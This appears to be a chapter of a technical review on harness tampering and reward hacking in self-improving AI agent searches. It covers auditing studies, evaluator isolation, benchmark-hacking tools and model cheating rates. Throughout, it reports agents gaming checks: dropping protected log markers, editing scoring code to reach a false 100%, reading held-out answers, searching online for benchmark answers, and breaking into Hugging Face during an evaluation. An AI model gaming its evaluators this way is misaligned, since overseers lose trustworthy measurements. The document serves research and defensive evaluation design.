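Reading every edit takes a lot of time. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tested whether a language model could do it, then audited the published records of several systems. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who ran the Terminal-Bench comparison.) They define "harness tampering" as a change to the agent harness that produces an illusory gain or breaks an integrity rule, such as a limit on access, without improving the agent's ability.

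They classify each case along two axes. One is the functional role of the code in the loop:

- Execution loads, configures and runs a candidate.
- Evaluation turns its outputs into measurements, scores or judgements.
- Selection decides which candidates to keep or promote.
- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation supplies candidates, records or memory to later cycles.

The other axis is which obligation the change breaks. The second violation in this table follows an example in the paper, and the others are hypothetical.

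| Obligation | What must hold | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Any non-empty answer counts as a solved task |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | The saved accuracy is always 1.0 |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its procedure | The agent gets extra attempts under a one-attempt rule |
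| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions and resources stay within permitted limits | The agent reads held-out answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its identity and contents | An edit weakens a protected test |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item has the right run, version and source | A parent's result appears under its child's name |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | Failed tasks are missing from the average |

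The DGM's missing markers belong under recording. The relevant obligation is probably the one about protected artifacts, since the instructions had put the markers off limits.

An auditor can apply both labels by comparing the code before and after a change, without knowing what the model intended or whether the change benefited the candidate. This makes the scheme easier to apply, but also broader than the earlier definition of tampering, which requires a higher score. For example, an agent that drops failures from a log that only people read breaks the completeness obligation without raising its score.

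### Pairs of planted edits

Real changes don't come with verified labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits. They started from recorded changes in DGM, HyperAgents and AFlow runs, each containing everything edited in one cycle. For each change, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits. In each pair, one edit breaks an obligation, and the other is a benign edit in the same place that appears to serve the same purpose. For example, one might save a fixed accuracy, while the other might round the real accuracy before saving it. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor shouldn't be able to tell them apart by style.

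In the classification test, the researchers pointed to particular lines and asked the auditor whether those lines were tampering. In the localization test, the auditor had to find the tampered lines in the whole change, which is closer to a real audit. The table shows some of the results. The columns after the first column of figures are for localization, and the costs are estimates for the whole test.

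| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits found | Benign edits flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The trained Qwen model found most of the tampered edits but flagged almost as many benign ones, so its warnings are weak evidence of tampering. Luna was far cheaper than the strongest auditors and did not perform much worse. It cost less than half a cent per sample across 1,801 localization samples, and Wang and colleagues chose it for their audit of real runs.

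Its error rates may differ there. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all the planted edits, though its prompt included real cases the researchers had identified by hand. The 6.3% also covers only the planted benign edits, so it doesn't include cases where Luna wrongly flagged another line in the same change.

### Testing the tampering rates

The audit of published runs covered about 890 cycles, judging by the reported totals and averages, and produced 774 findings. Luna examined each cycle's change in a single call.

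| System | Cycles with at least one finding | Findings per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

Wang and colleagues included ScientistOne, an automated research system, as a boundary case. Its agents edit the workspace where they carry out tasks, but the system doesn't evolve its own agent harness.

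The DGM figure is surprising because Sakana AI had reviewed the changes in its experiments and reported that, apart from the cases it described, they focused solely on improving coding. Wang and colleagues' broader definition may explain part of the disagreement, but Luna's false alarms could also explain much of it.

A change can contain many edits, and each one is an opportunity for a false alarm. If Luna flags each benign edit 6.3% of the time, independently of the others, it will flag a clean change containing n of them with probability

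$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^n$$

For ten edits, this is 48%. To see what this does to the reported rates, suppose that a tampered change contains one tampered edit as well as n benign ones. Luna misses the tampered edit 25.1% of the time. If π is the true share of tampered changes, the share that Luna flags is

$$F = \pi\,(1 - 0.251 \times 0.937^{\,n}) + (1 - \pi)(1 - 0.937^{\,n})$$

Solving for π gives very different answers depending on n.

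| Benign edits per change | Clean changes flagged | True share for DGM | True share for HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 65% | 85% |
| 10 | 48% | 39% | 66% |
| 15 | 62% | 3% | 40% |

The DGM's 63.1% could mean that tampering occurred in about two-thirds of its cycles or in hardly any. Wang and colleagues write that real changes often span many edits in several files, but the paper doesn't give the average number of edits per change.

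This calculation probably overstates the problem in one respect, because the planted benign edits closely resemble tampering. An ordinary edit, such as one to a search tool, should be less likely to set off an alarm. AFlow's rate of 18.3% is lower than the 28% that five such edits would produce in clean changes.

The assumption of independence doesn't fit the data well either. If Luna's findings for ADAS, which average 1.12 per cycle, were all independent false alarms at the measured rate, at most 69% of cycles would have one or more. Luna flagged 84.6%. For HyperAgents, the limit is about 62%, and Luna flagged 73.6%. The findings are spread more evenly across cycles than independent false alarms would be. Widespread tampering could explain this, but so could a tendency for Luna to report one finding whenever it has to look for tampering. Running Luna on whole changes that people had already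 examined and found clean would help distinguish these explanations.

It would help even more to know what share of Luna's findings hold up when checked by hand. Checking even 100 randomly chosen findings would settle much of the uncertainty about false alarms. Wang and colleagues did check a sample, to see whether Luna's performance on planted edits carried over to real ones, but they leave the details to supplementary material, and the paper itself doesn't state how many findings held up.

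Even a correct finding wouldn't show that a reported score was too high. In the DGM's main runs, hidden tests determined the SWE-bench score, so a false entry in an agent's own log could not make a broken patch pass. Bad record-keeping is also unlikely to explain why the best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent, since that search did not use Polyglot.

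The findings for HyperAgents need similar care. Luna assigned 59% of them to evaluation, even though the system's evaluation protocol was fixed. Some of these may concern the agents' work, since one of their tasks is to judge research papers. Others may concern the performance tracking that the agents built, where a false figure could mislead the agents in the next round of editing without changing the official score.

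The labels are also unreliable. Luna identified the correct role for only 40.2% of planted edits and the correct obligation for 46.0%, counting missed edits as wrong. Wang and colleagues report a distinct profile of problems for each system; in AFlow, for example, 48% of the findings concern provenance. These profiles are tentative because the labels are so inaccurate and AFlow has only 21 findings.

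The study shows that current language models can find most planted violations at low cost, so they are useful for deciding which edits a person should read first. The planted edits were based on real cases, which indicates that violations also occur in practice, at least in the researchers' judgement. The percentages are best read as the share of cycles that one auditor would send for review.

### How an early edit reaches the final agent

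A child agent starts with its parent's code, so if an edit in the fifth cycle corrupts the records, every descendant inherits the fault unless another edit removes it. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of each system's best agent and counted the findings that were still active. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents, 3.5 in the DGM, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. The published ADAS records don't contain enough information to reconstruct its lineages. In HyperAgents and the DGM, some findings from the first ten cycles remained after 80 to 100 cycles.

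These counts carry over Luna's errors. A false alarm about an early edit stays in the count for as long as the edit survives, and a longer lineage offers more edits to flag. At the DGM's average of 1.18 findings per cycle, three typical ancestors would be enough to produce 3.5. The accumulation is therefore no evidence that selection favoured the flagged edits. Testing that would require comparing winning lineages with branches that died out. (Whether selection can breed a general disposition to cheat is a further question, taken up with the arguments about the evaluator.)

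Even if the counts are too high, inheritance is a problem because it can hide a fault from the comparisons researchers usually make. The agent in the earlier example solves 100 of 200 tasks but scores 67% because it leaves half its failures out of the log. A descendant with the same fault solves 120 tasks and scores 75%. The descendant is better, and the curve of scores rises much as it should, so researchers can't tell from comparing parent and child that both scores are inflated.

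The fault does harm when the search compares agents from different branches. An agent without the fault that solves 120 tasks scores 60% and ranks below the faulty agent that solves only 100. Under the DGM's formula for choosing parents, the faulty agent would have a weight of 0.84 and the better agent 0.73, if neither had children yet. Building on the faulty agent would then spread the fault further. A fault that always records a perfect score is worse, because the search can no longer tell good descendants from bad ones.

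Held-out tasks don't help if the same faulty code writes the log for those tasks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) therefore also requires a grader that doesn't share the systematic errors of the one that guided the search. The paper examines 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% reported results on tasks not used for selection, but only 22% tested the results of two or more reruns of the full loop. Each rerun starts from the original agent, before any edit could have introduced the fault, so if similar faults keep appearing, the cause is probably in the set-up rather than one unlucky edit.

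When an edit changes the evaluator partway through a search, researchers have to separate the change in the agent from the change in the measurement. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes scoring the same frozen candidates with both versions of the evaluator and with a protected reference.

Suppose a parent solves 100 of 200 tasks and logs them all. Its child solves 104 but introduces the logging fault.

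| | Old logging | New logging | Protected reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Child | 52% | 68% | 52% |

The search would have recorded a rise from 50% to 68%. Scoring both agents the same way reduces the gain to one or two percentage points, and the reference shows that the old logging was the accurate one. The comparison requires a reference that none of the candidates could edit.

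## Keeping the evaluation out of the candidate's reach

Designers can protect part of an evaluation in three ways. They can make it unreadable so the candidate cannot copy it, make it unwritable so the candidate cannot change it, or have a separate program work out the same information independently. Only the third protects evidence that the candidate produces. File permissions could not have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 from dropping its log markers, for example, because writing the log was part of its job.

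### What needs protection

Most of the mechanisms below use containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and limited access to the rest of the machine. A container starts from an image, which is a package of files prepared in advance.

| Part of the evaluation | Property required | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | Unwritable, and preferably unreadable | Runs in a separate container, from a trusted copy |
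| Tests | Unwritable; hidden tests also unreadable | Enter the scoring container only after the candidate has stopped |
| Reference answers | Unreadable | Never in the candidate's image, and no network to fetch them |
| Clock | Independently measured | The host machine times the run from outside the container |
| Result records | Unwritable | The scorer writes them to storage that the candidate has no access to |
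| Selection code | Unwritable, with averages recomputed | A separate process works from the individual results |

Agents do better honest work when they can run some of the tests than when every test is hidden. Designers can let the agent run and even edit a copy of the visible tests, then score its work with their own copy.

Result records and selection code need protection even when the scoring is sound. If a candidate can overwrite a stored average, one false number is enough to make it a parent. The selection program should recalculate each average from the individual results and check that every task has a result.

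### One evaluation, step by step

A sound evaluation of one candidate could go as follows.

1. **Build the candidate.** One container holds the candidate's code and the software it needs, but nothing used for scoring. The build may need the network to install packages. Afterwards, the evaluation harness freezes the result and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes.
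2. **Run it without network or answers.** Each task gets a fresh container, so nothing carries over from one task to the next. The host limits time and memory.
3. **Export only the output.** The evaluation harness stops the container and copies out the answer, such as a patch, as plain data. It checks the size and format, and discards everything else.
4. **Score the output in a fresh environment.** A new container starts from a trusted image that includes the tests.
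5. **Record the result.** The scorer writes the outcome, the task and the candidate's hash to a log that the candidate cannot reach. A missing result counts as a failure.
6. **Rerun the winners from scratch.** The evaluation harness rebuilds the best candidates from their source code and repeats all the earlier steps.

The ban on network access usually needs one exception, because most agents call a language model on a remote server. A gateway outside the container can forward those calls and block everything else. It can also keep an independent record of the tool calls in the model's responses. If the model's provider offers built-in web search, designers have to switch it off.

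For coding tasks, scoring is the hardest step to isolate because the tests have to run the candidate's code. A fresh container removes anything else the agent left behind, but if the submitted code and the tests run in the same process, the code may still be able to influence the verdict. It is safer to run the code in one container and the test program in another. The test program sends inputs, receives outputs and compares them with expected values that never leave its own container. This is harder when tests call a project's internal functions directly, as many of SWE-bench's do.

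A winning candidate's score can drop on a rerun without any tampering, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores can overstate the winner's by several points. A much larger drop is a reason to read the candidate's code.

### Harmony Harness with and without its protections

The Harmony Harness search, described earlier, follows much of this procedure. Its proposer may rewrite any part of the agent harness but nothing used to score it. Yu and colleagues run every evaluation in an isolated container with the network disabled and limits on processing, memory and time. The container image never includes the solutions or the held-out tasks. The search program also saves a copy of the evaluator, task definitions and tests before every edit and restores it afterwards.

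The restore and the container guard against interference at different times. The restore undoes changes that the proposer makes while editing the agent harness. The container limits what the finished agent can do while it works on a task.

Yu and colleagues removed both protections as a test. The agent edited the scoring program, and the reported score was 100% on every measure. This shows that the threat is real for a current model, but the paper doesn't report how many runs it took. Because they removed both protections at once, we also can't tell whether either alone would have been enough. The researchers add that the published Meta-Harness code has no hard constraint protecting the scoring files, so anyone who uses it has to supply one.

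During editing, each type of edit may change files only in certain directories, and the editing tool reverts changes made anywhere else. Before a child is scored, automatic checks also confirm that it still contains all of its parent's named self-tests, because deleting a failing test is the easiest way to get past it.

One weakness remains in how Yu and colleagues count results. They leave a task out of a run if the infrastructure fails, for instance when a busy machine causes a timeout. They disclose this practice and say these failures have nothing to do with the agent harness under test. But it isn't always clear whether a slow machine or a slow candidate caused a timeout, and leaving out a slow candidate's timeouts inflates its score just as unlogged failures do. Rerunning tasks that time out on another machine, and counting a second timeout as a failure, would remove most of this risk.

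Even with every protection in place, one variant of the search reached a false 100% by gaming the grader.

### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

Google offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, and customers supply their own evaluators. For them, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends these precautions:

- Reject programs that contain forbidden operations, such as calls to the operating system.
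- Check that the code outside the marked editable block is unchanged.
- Run the program twice on the same input and require identical outputs.
- Suspect a program that finishes within microseconds, because it may contain a stored answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see.
- Use fixed random seeds, and validate the winners on held-out data.

Several of these measures suit programs better than agents. A coding agent has to open files and run commands, so banning those operations would stop it from working, and its limits have to come from the container instead. Agents also give different outputs on identical inputs, so designers can learn little from a mismatch between two runs. Even for programs, speed is an ambiguous sign. If the task is to find one good packing of shapes, a program that simply prints a good packing has done what was asked.

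The check on frozen code protects the same thing as Harmony Harness's restore, but it also leaves evidence of tampering. Restoring files without a record can hide a candidate's attempt to change them, so it makes sense to log every change before undoing it. An attempt to change the scoring code is a reason to examine the candidate's whole lineage.

According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the service accepts a score only with the matching token it issued for that program. This prevents two workers from scoring the same program twice, but it doesn't establish that the score is right. The token should stay with the scoring process, where the candidate can't access it. Another setting determines whether the model sees the fixed code around the editable block. The default hides that code, but Google recommends showing it for complex problems, so the scoring code should be in a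 separate file.

If programs break a rule despite a penalty, Google Cloud recommends making the penalty much larger and, if that fails, adding an explicit instruction to the problem description. Rejecting those programs outright, as discussed under numeric scores, is more reliable than either.

### Why fixed seeds help and can still be fitted

A seed is a number a computer uses to generate a sequence of random-looking values. An evaluator that always uses the same seed tests every candidate on the same inputs, so a deterministic program always gets the same score and anyone can reproduce the result.

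Facing the same inputs makes comparisons more precise. If two candidates' scores each have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If a program solves half of all possible inputs, its score on 30 random ones has a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points. The difference between two such programs' scores has a standard deviation of 12.9 points if each program gets separate inputs. If they share inputs and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, because the programs tend to fail on the same cases, this falls to 5.8 points.

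But a fixed seed turns the random inputs into a fixed list of tasks, and a search can overfit to that list. Suppose 50 such programs are equally good, and any two have a correlation of 0.8. The highest scorer should get about 59% on the shared inputs, but it averages 50% with a new seed. Rerunning it with the same seed repeats the lucky draw of inputs and gives exactly the same score, so the result looks free of luck.

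Using new inputs for each cycle, the compromise suggested for random unit tests, also works here and keeps most of the benefit. Candidates from different cycles then need rescoring on the same inputs before comparison. The final test should use seeds chosen after the search ends. Google's advice to validate winners on held-out data serves the same purpose, as long as that data doesn't come from the search's seed.

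### Auditing a benchmark before the search

Designers who adopt an existing benchmark also adopt its weaknesses. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built for an audit scored at least 73% on all eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a training run whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend because of leaked solutions, without a similar rise on other benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR investigated that August and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked.

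The Berkeley researchers have since automated their audit and extended it to ten benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes their tool, BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for flaws and then tests whether those flaws allow a high score without the intended work. BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how exposed a benchmark is.

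The researchers then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack ran again, it often found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repair, it was below 10% on those four and zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could find no further exploits in those two, but a stronger agent might.

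The benchmarks that were hard to repair had riskier designs, such as running the agent and evaluator in the same environment. The Berkeley team calls such flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". The step-by-step procedure above separates the candidate from the scorer at the start because the candidate could still interfere with checks added to a shared environment.

The team also published a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. One of the easiest tests on it is to run an agent that returns only empty answers, since any task on which it scores points is flawed. This test would also have exposed the default rating in Wahi's prototype.

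BenchJack looks for ways to get points without doing the task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which looks for contradictions between parts of a task. A language model reads the instructions, reference solution, scoring script and description of the software environment together. It checks each part, merges findings with the same cause, and reports each defect with evidence and a confidence rating. Simple automatic checks run alongside it.

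One defect it found was in a task that asked for molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing a chemical structure as a line of text. The scoring script looked for the drugs' ordinary names, so it rejected answers that followed the instructions. Several rounds of human review had missed this.

The developers of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, confirmed 12 defects that BenchGuard had found in it. That count doesn't measure how many defects BenchGuard missed. A second test, on 50 bioinformatics tasks, gives a better idea because experts had already revised 17 of them independently. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues, and five models together identified 20 of them exactly. The whole audit cost less than $15.

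Combining five models' findings also combines their false alarms. Tu and colleagues report how often the findings match known issues, but this isn't a false-alarm rate, because some unmatched findings may be real defects. They leave the decision on each finding to experts. At about 30 cents a task, the audit is still a sensible way to decide which tasks people should check first. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to 168 benchmarks, using an auditor that can also run code and inspect containers.

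### What isolation can't fix

Isolation ensures that the score comes from the intended measurement, but not that the measurement is good. A perfectly protected test suite with three leap-year tests will still accept a program that checks only for divisibility by four. BenchGuard can help with this problem.

Isolation also cannot remove answers that a model memorized during training. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found evidence that all the models it tested had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. Such a model can reproduce an answer even in a container with no network access. Candidates built on the same model share the same memorized answers, so memorization may not affect their ranking much unless the search finds a prompt that helps the model reproduce them.

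Tasks that need the live internet are a harder case. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation being simulated. Internet access is a common cause. NIST cites Scale AI's finding that some models looked up benchmark answers online, and that blocking Hugging Face alone reduced performance by about 15%. Copies may exist on other sites, so the full effect could be larger.

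Cursor, which makes AI coding software, compared scores under a standard evaluation harness and a stricter one. On SWE-bench Pro, the stricter harness lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 20.7, but it lowered the older Opus 4.6's by less than one point. Cursor concludes that newer models exploit benchmarks much more often, though GPT models generally had smaller gaps. Stricter rules can also remove legitimate help, so cheating may not explain the whole difference. Even part of such a gap matters for an outer loop, because an edit that encourages an agent to look for existing answers could raise the score more than a real improvement would.

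If a task only requires reading documentation, designers can supply a saved copy of the relevant pages, which also keeps the task stable. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by ddkang, OSWorld's reliance on outdated versions of websites understated agents' performance by 28 percentage points. But a saved copy won't work for tasks such as researching today's news or dealing with a site that responds to the agent. Those need a gateway that permits only necessary sites and logs every request, and someone still has to check the log for answers the agent shouldn't have found.

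Keeping tests secret prevents outsiders from finding errors in them. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench's tests because they were available, and BenchGuard can't work without the reference solution and scoring script. If a team keeps everything private, others have to trust both its protections and its tests without checking them.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring code and a sample of the tasks, and give independent auditors private access to the rest. Before the search starts, the team can also publish a hash of the hidden tests. Once it releases the tests, anyone can use the hash to check that nobody changed them after seeing the results.

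## Is the evaluator really the weak point? The argument and its objections

The argument that the evaluator is the weak point in an agent search has four premises:

1. Selection responds only to the score.
2. Every practical evaluator of open-ended work makes errors.
3. A stronger search finds errors that raise the score.
4. The search keeps what it finds, and later candidates inherit it.

If these hold, the outer loop will drift towards whatever the evaluator rewards, including behaviour the designers never wanted. No component needs to aim for this. The proposer may only be trying to write a better tool, and the acceptance rule may be one line of code that compares two numbers.

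### What the proposer contributes

Under most acceptance rules, selection does respond only to the score, but it can choose only among the candidates that the proposer writes. GenProg's edits were random, so the score determined almost entirely where the search went. A language model's proposals also depend on its instructions, and the model may recognise a shortcut that exploits the evaluator and decline to write it.

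How much protection this gives depends on the length of the search. If the proposer writes an edit that exploits the evaluator with probability p in each cycle, the chance of at least one such edit in K cycles is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

A proposer that does this once in a hundred cycles has about a 10% chance of doing it at least once in ten cycles and a 55% chance in eighty, the length of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run. One such edit may be enough to affect later cycles, because a high score makes the search likely to build on it. The proposer therefore has to refrain very reliably, and in the case of the missing log markers, an explicit instruction did not prevent the edit.

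*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) goes further and removes the score from the search altogether. Its starting agent is adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, tool calls and resulting code changes, and then edits a copy of itself. The copy does the next round of editing whether or not it is better. Two lineages run side by side for ten generations and can read each other's latest records. The researchers instruct the "capability" lineage to look for missing abilities and the "adaptive" lineage to get better at changing course when a plan fails. They do not select among candidates, and test only the last agent in each lineage.

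| Models | Benchmark | Initial agent | Capability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 | SWE-bench Verified | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

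The average of the two final agents beats the initial agent in every row, by about 1 to 7 points. Some gains are tiny. On the 60 Multilingual tasks, one DeepSeek agent solved three more than the initial agent and the other solved one fewer. Yang and colleagues also ran only one search for each pair of models, and they say further work should check how consistently the gains appear.

They also ran two searches that used scores on ten SWE-bench tasks to choose the final agent. On 110 other tasks, the agents from those searches solved 77.3% and 76.4% with GPT, compared with 78.2% and 75.5% for SelfSearch. With DeepSeek, they solved 81.8% and 86.4%, compared with 87.3% for both SelfSearch agents. SelfSearch was cheaper, at $6.52 and $4.03 per search, while the others cost between $7.53 and $12.35. But the researchers did not match the budgets, and ten tasks are too few to evaluate an agent well.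 If an agent solves 80% of tasks, its score on ten of them has a standard error of about 13 points. The comparison shows that a search can do without a very noisy score, but it does not test whether a search can do without a good one.

The edits are more informative. In the first two generations, the GPT agents added a tool that replaces an exact piece of text and another that shows a range of lines. The Darwin Gödel Machine arrived at much the same tools using thousands of dollars' worth of benchmark runs. So some improvements that seem to result from selection probably come from language models' prior knowledge of good tools.

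Yang and colleagues also did some of the steering themselves, refining the goal prompts over pilot searches by reading the agents' edits, without using benchmark scores. A search without scores can't reject a harmful edit, so anyone who wants to use the result still has to evaluate it. The advantage is that errors in that evaluation can only distort the final measurement and no longer shape the agent.

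### Errors that a search can and cannot use

The premise that every practical evaluator makes errors has the most evidence. Even an exact proof checker can't establish that a theorem matches what its author meant. Tools for catching cheating also make errors. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge read the records of agents attempting security puzzles and missed cheating buried in records of more than a hundred messages. The researchers added pattern matching and human review to compensate.

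But an evaluator can have many errors without a search exploiting any of them. The proposer must be able to write an edit that triggers the error, and that edit must be easier to find than a real improvement of similar value. The bugs in Lean's kernel were exploitable in principle, but if an agent search can raise its score by choosing lemmas better, it will probably find that improvement first.

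This suggests that exploits should become more common as a search goes on, because easy improvements run out while the evaluator's errors remain. The SpecBench group's earlier experiments on GPU kernels fit this pattern, since the gap between isolated and real-world success grew between ten and a hundred steps. A newer result from the same company, Weco AI, suggests the opposite.

### A lineage in which reward hacking fell

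*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a search over agents that write and improve code for machine-learning and optimisation problems. In an eight-day run, it produced 99 rewrites of a simple starting agent and accepted seven. The researchers then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a type of task the search had not used.

Each agent tried to make kernels run faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network, for a total of 38 kernel-program pairs. They counted a pair as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

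| Agent | Pairs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Accepted at step 85 (final) | 32% |
| Built by Weco's engineers | 39% |

All four agents used the same model, with a limit of 20 steps and three runs per pair. The final rate is lower than that of the human-built agent, a well-engineered product, but only by three pairs. The fall from 55% to 32% is nine pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of that fall would be about 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though the possibility is not negligible. The rates also come from a single lineage.

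The measure can also count honest attempts as hacking, because a kernel may lose its speedup in training simply by working badly alongside other code. An agent that produced fewer kernels above the 2% threshold would have fewer chances to count as hacking.

Srikanth and colleagues write that the rates "do not identify which rewrites produced it". One candidate is an instruction that the final agent puts in every prompt for writing code, with a warning that private data will determine the score and a request for solutions that generalise. Another rewrite penalises solutions with unusually high scores, but it can't be the cause, because it never changed which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs.

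The way the search graded its candidates may explain why such an instruction survived. While working on a task, an agent saw only a public score. The search graded the agent on private data, so an agent whose solutions did well only on the public score got a low grade. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A search that selected on that score would have counted them as improvements.

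The falling rate therefore contradicts the view that selecting on a number always increases gaming. It fits the view that a search favors whatever its evaluator rewards, since one common kind of gaming did not raise this evaluator's score. A second run that selected on the public score would have tested this explanation directly.

AIDE² also edited part of its own evaluation. One task's private scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the search repaired the broken evaluation and did not exploit it. But the repair would tend to raise the agent's score, so a search would favour it for that reason alone. The patch also shows that the candidate's code could affect how a private score was produced, so a person making the repair would have been safer.

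The acceptance rule determines whether a search keeps its mistakes. AIDE² builds only on the agent with the best grade so far, which discards most bad rewrites but makes any wrongly accepted one the basis for everything that follows. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can derail the search in this way. An archive spreads that risk over many lineages but, as with inherited tampering, also gives a fault more places to survive.

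### Is the outer loop goal-directed?

The outer loop can be said to have the goal of a high score, in a weak sense. A process is goal-directed in this sense if it tends to reach the same kind of result from different starting points, and by another route when someone blocks the first. Krcah's search for jumping creatures met this standard. It found a new exploit after he changed the measure, though nothing in the program represented height as an aim. The description is still useful because it leads designers to expect another exploit after they fix the first.

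In a stronger sense, a goal-directed system represents its goal and chooses actions because it expects them to achieve it. An acceptance rule does neither. It compares existing candidates, and if the designers replace the evaluator, it applies the new scores and does nothing to prevent the change. The proposer may well plan to raise the score, particularly if instructed to. But that plan is the proposer's and may last for only one cycle. A different model working with the same score might plan something else.

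Selection biases the search towards high scores, and this bias becomes stronger with more candidates and cycles. Even the weaker description is less accurate than this and can lead to bad predictions, because a process that was very good at reaching high scores would soon find the largest exploit available. Real agent searches run for only tens or hundreds of cycles, and SelfSearch suggests that a language model would make many of their edits anyway.

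### How much depends on the model

If the proposer matters so much, the weak point may be the model's disposition rather than the evaluator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, which it defines as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to take a shortcut. All five models it tested cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

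AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes these rates as lower bounds, because the language model that monitored the runs may have missed some cases. It reports no clear trend with capability and concludes that the way developers train a model substantially affects how often it cheats. Other evidence on capability is mixed. NIST notes that more capable models generally cheated more on the impossible versions of coding benchmarks, while Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship across 22 models.

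Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, found much larger differences between models. The benchmark, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents hard tasks in settings where they should clearly do their own work, such as a job interview, and leaves clues to a way of cheating. The cheating rate, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. These rates aren't comparable with AISI's, since CheatBench plants opportunities to cheat and usually doesn't state the rules.

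A single cheating rate also hides differences between tasks and between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research but never in creative writing, while Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and in all of the professional assignments. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and acted on a smaller share of the clues they found.

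The agent harness can matter as much as the model in how often an agent cheats. Phan and colleagues tested six models in their developers' own harnesses and in a general-purpose one, leaving out one category that doesn't use tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time in its developer's harness and 96.6% in the general-purpose one. That 55-point difference is larger than the spread among the six models in their developers' harnesses, where rates ranged from 41.6% to 86.4%. For the other five models, however, changing the harness moved the rate by less than 12 points.

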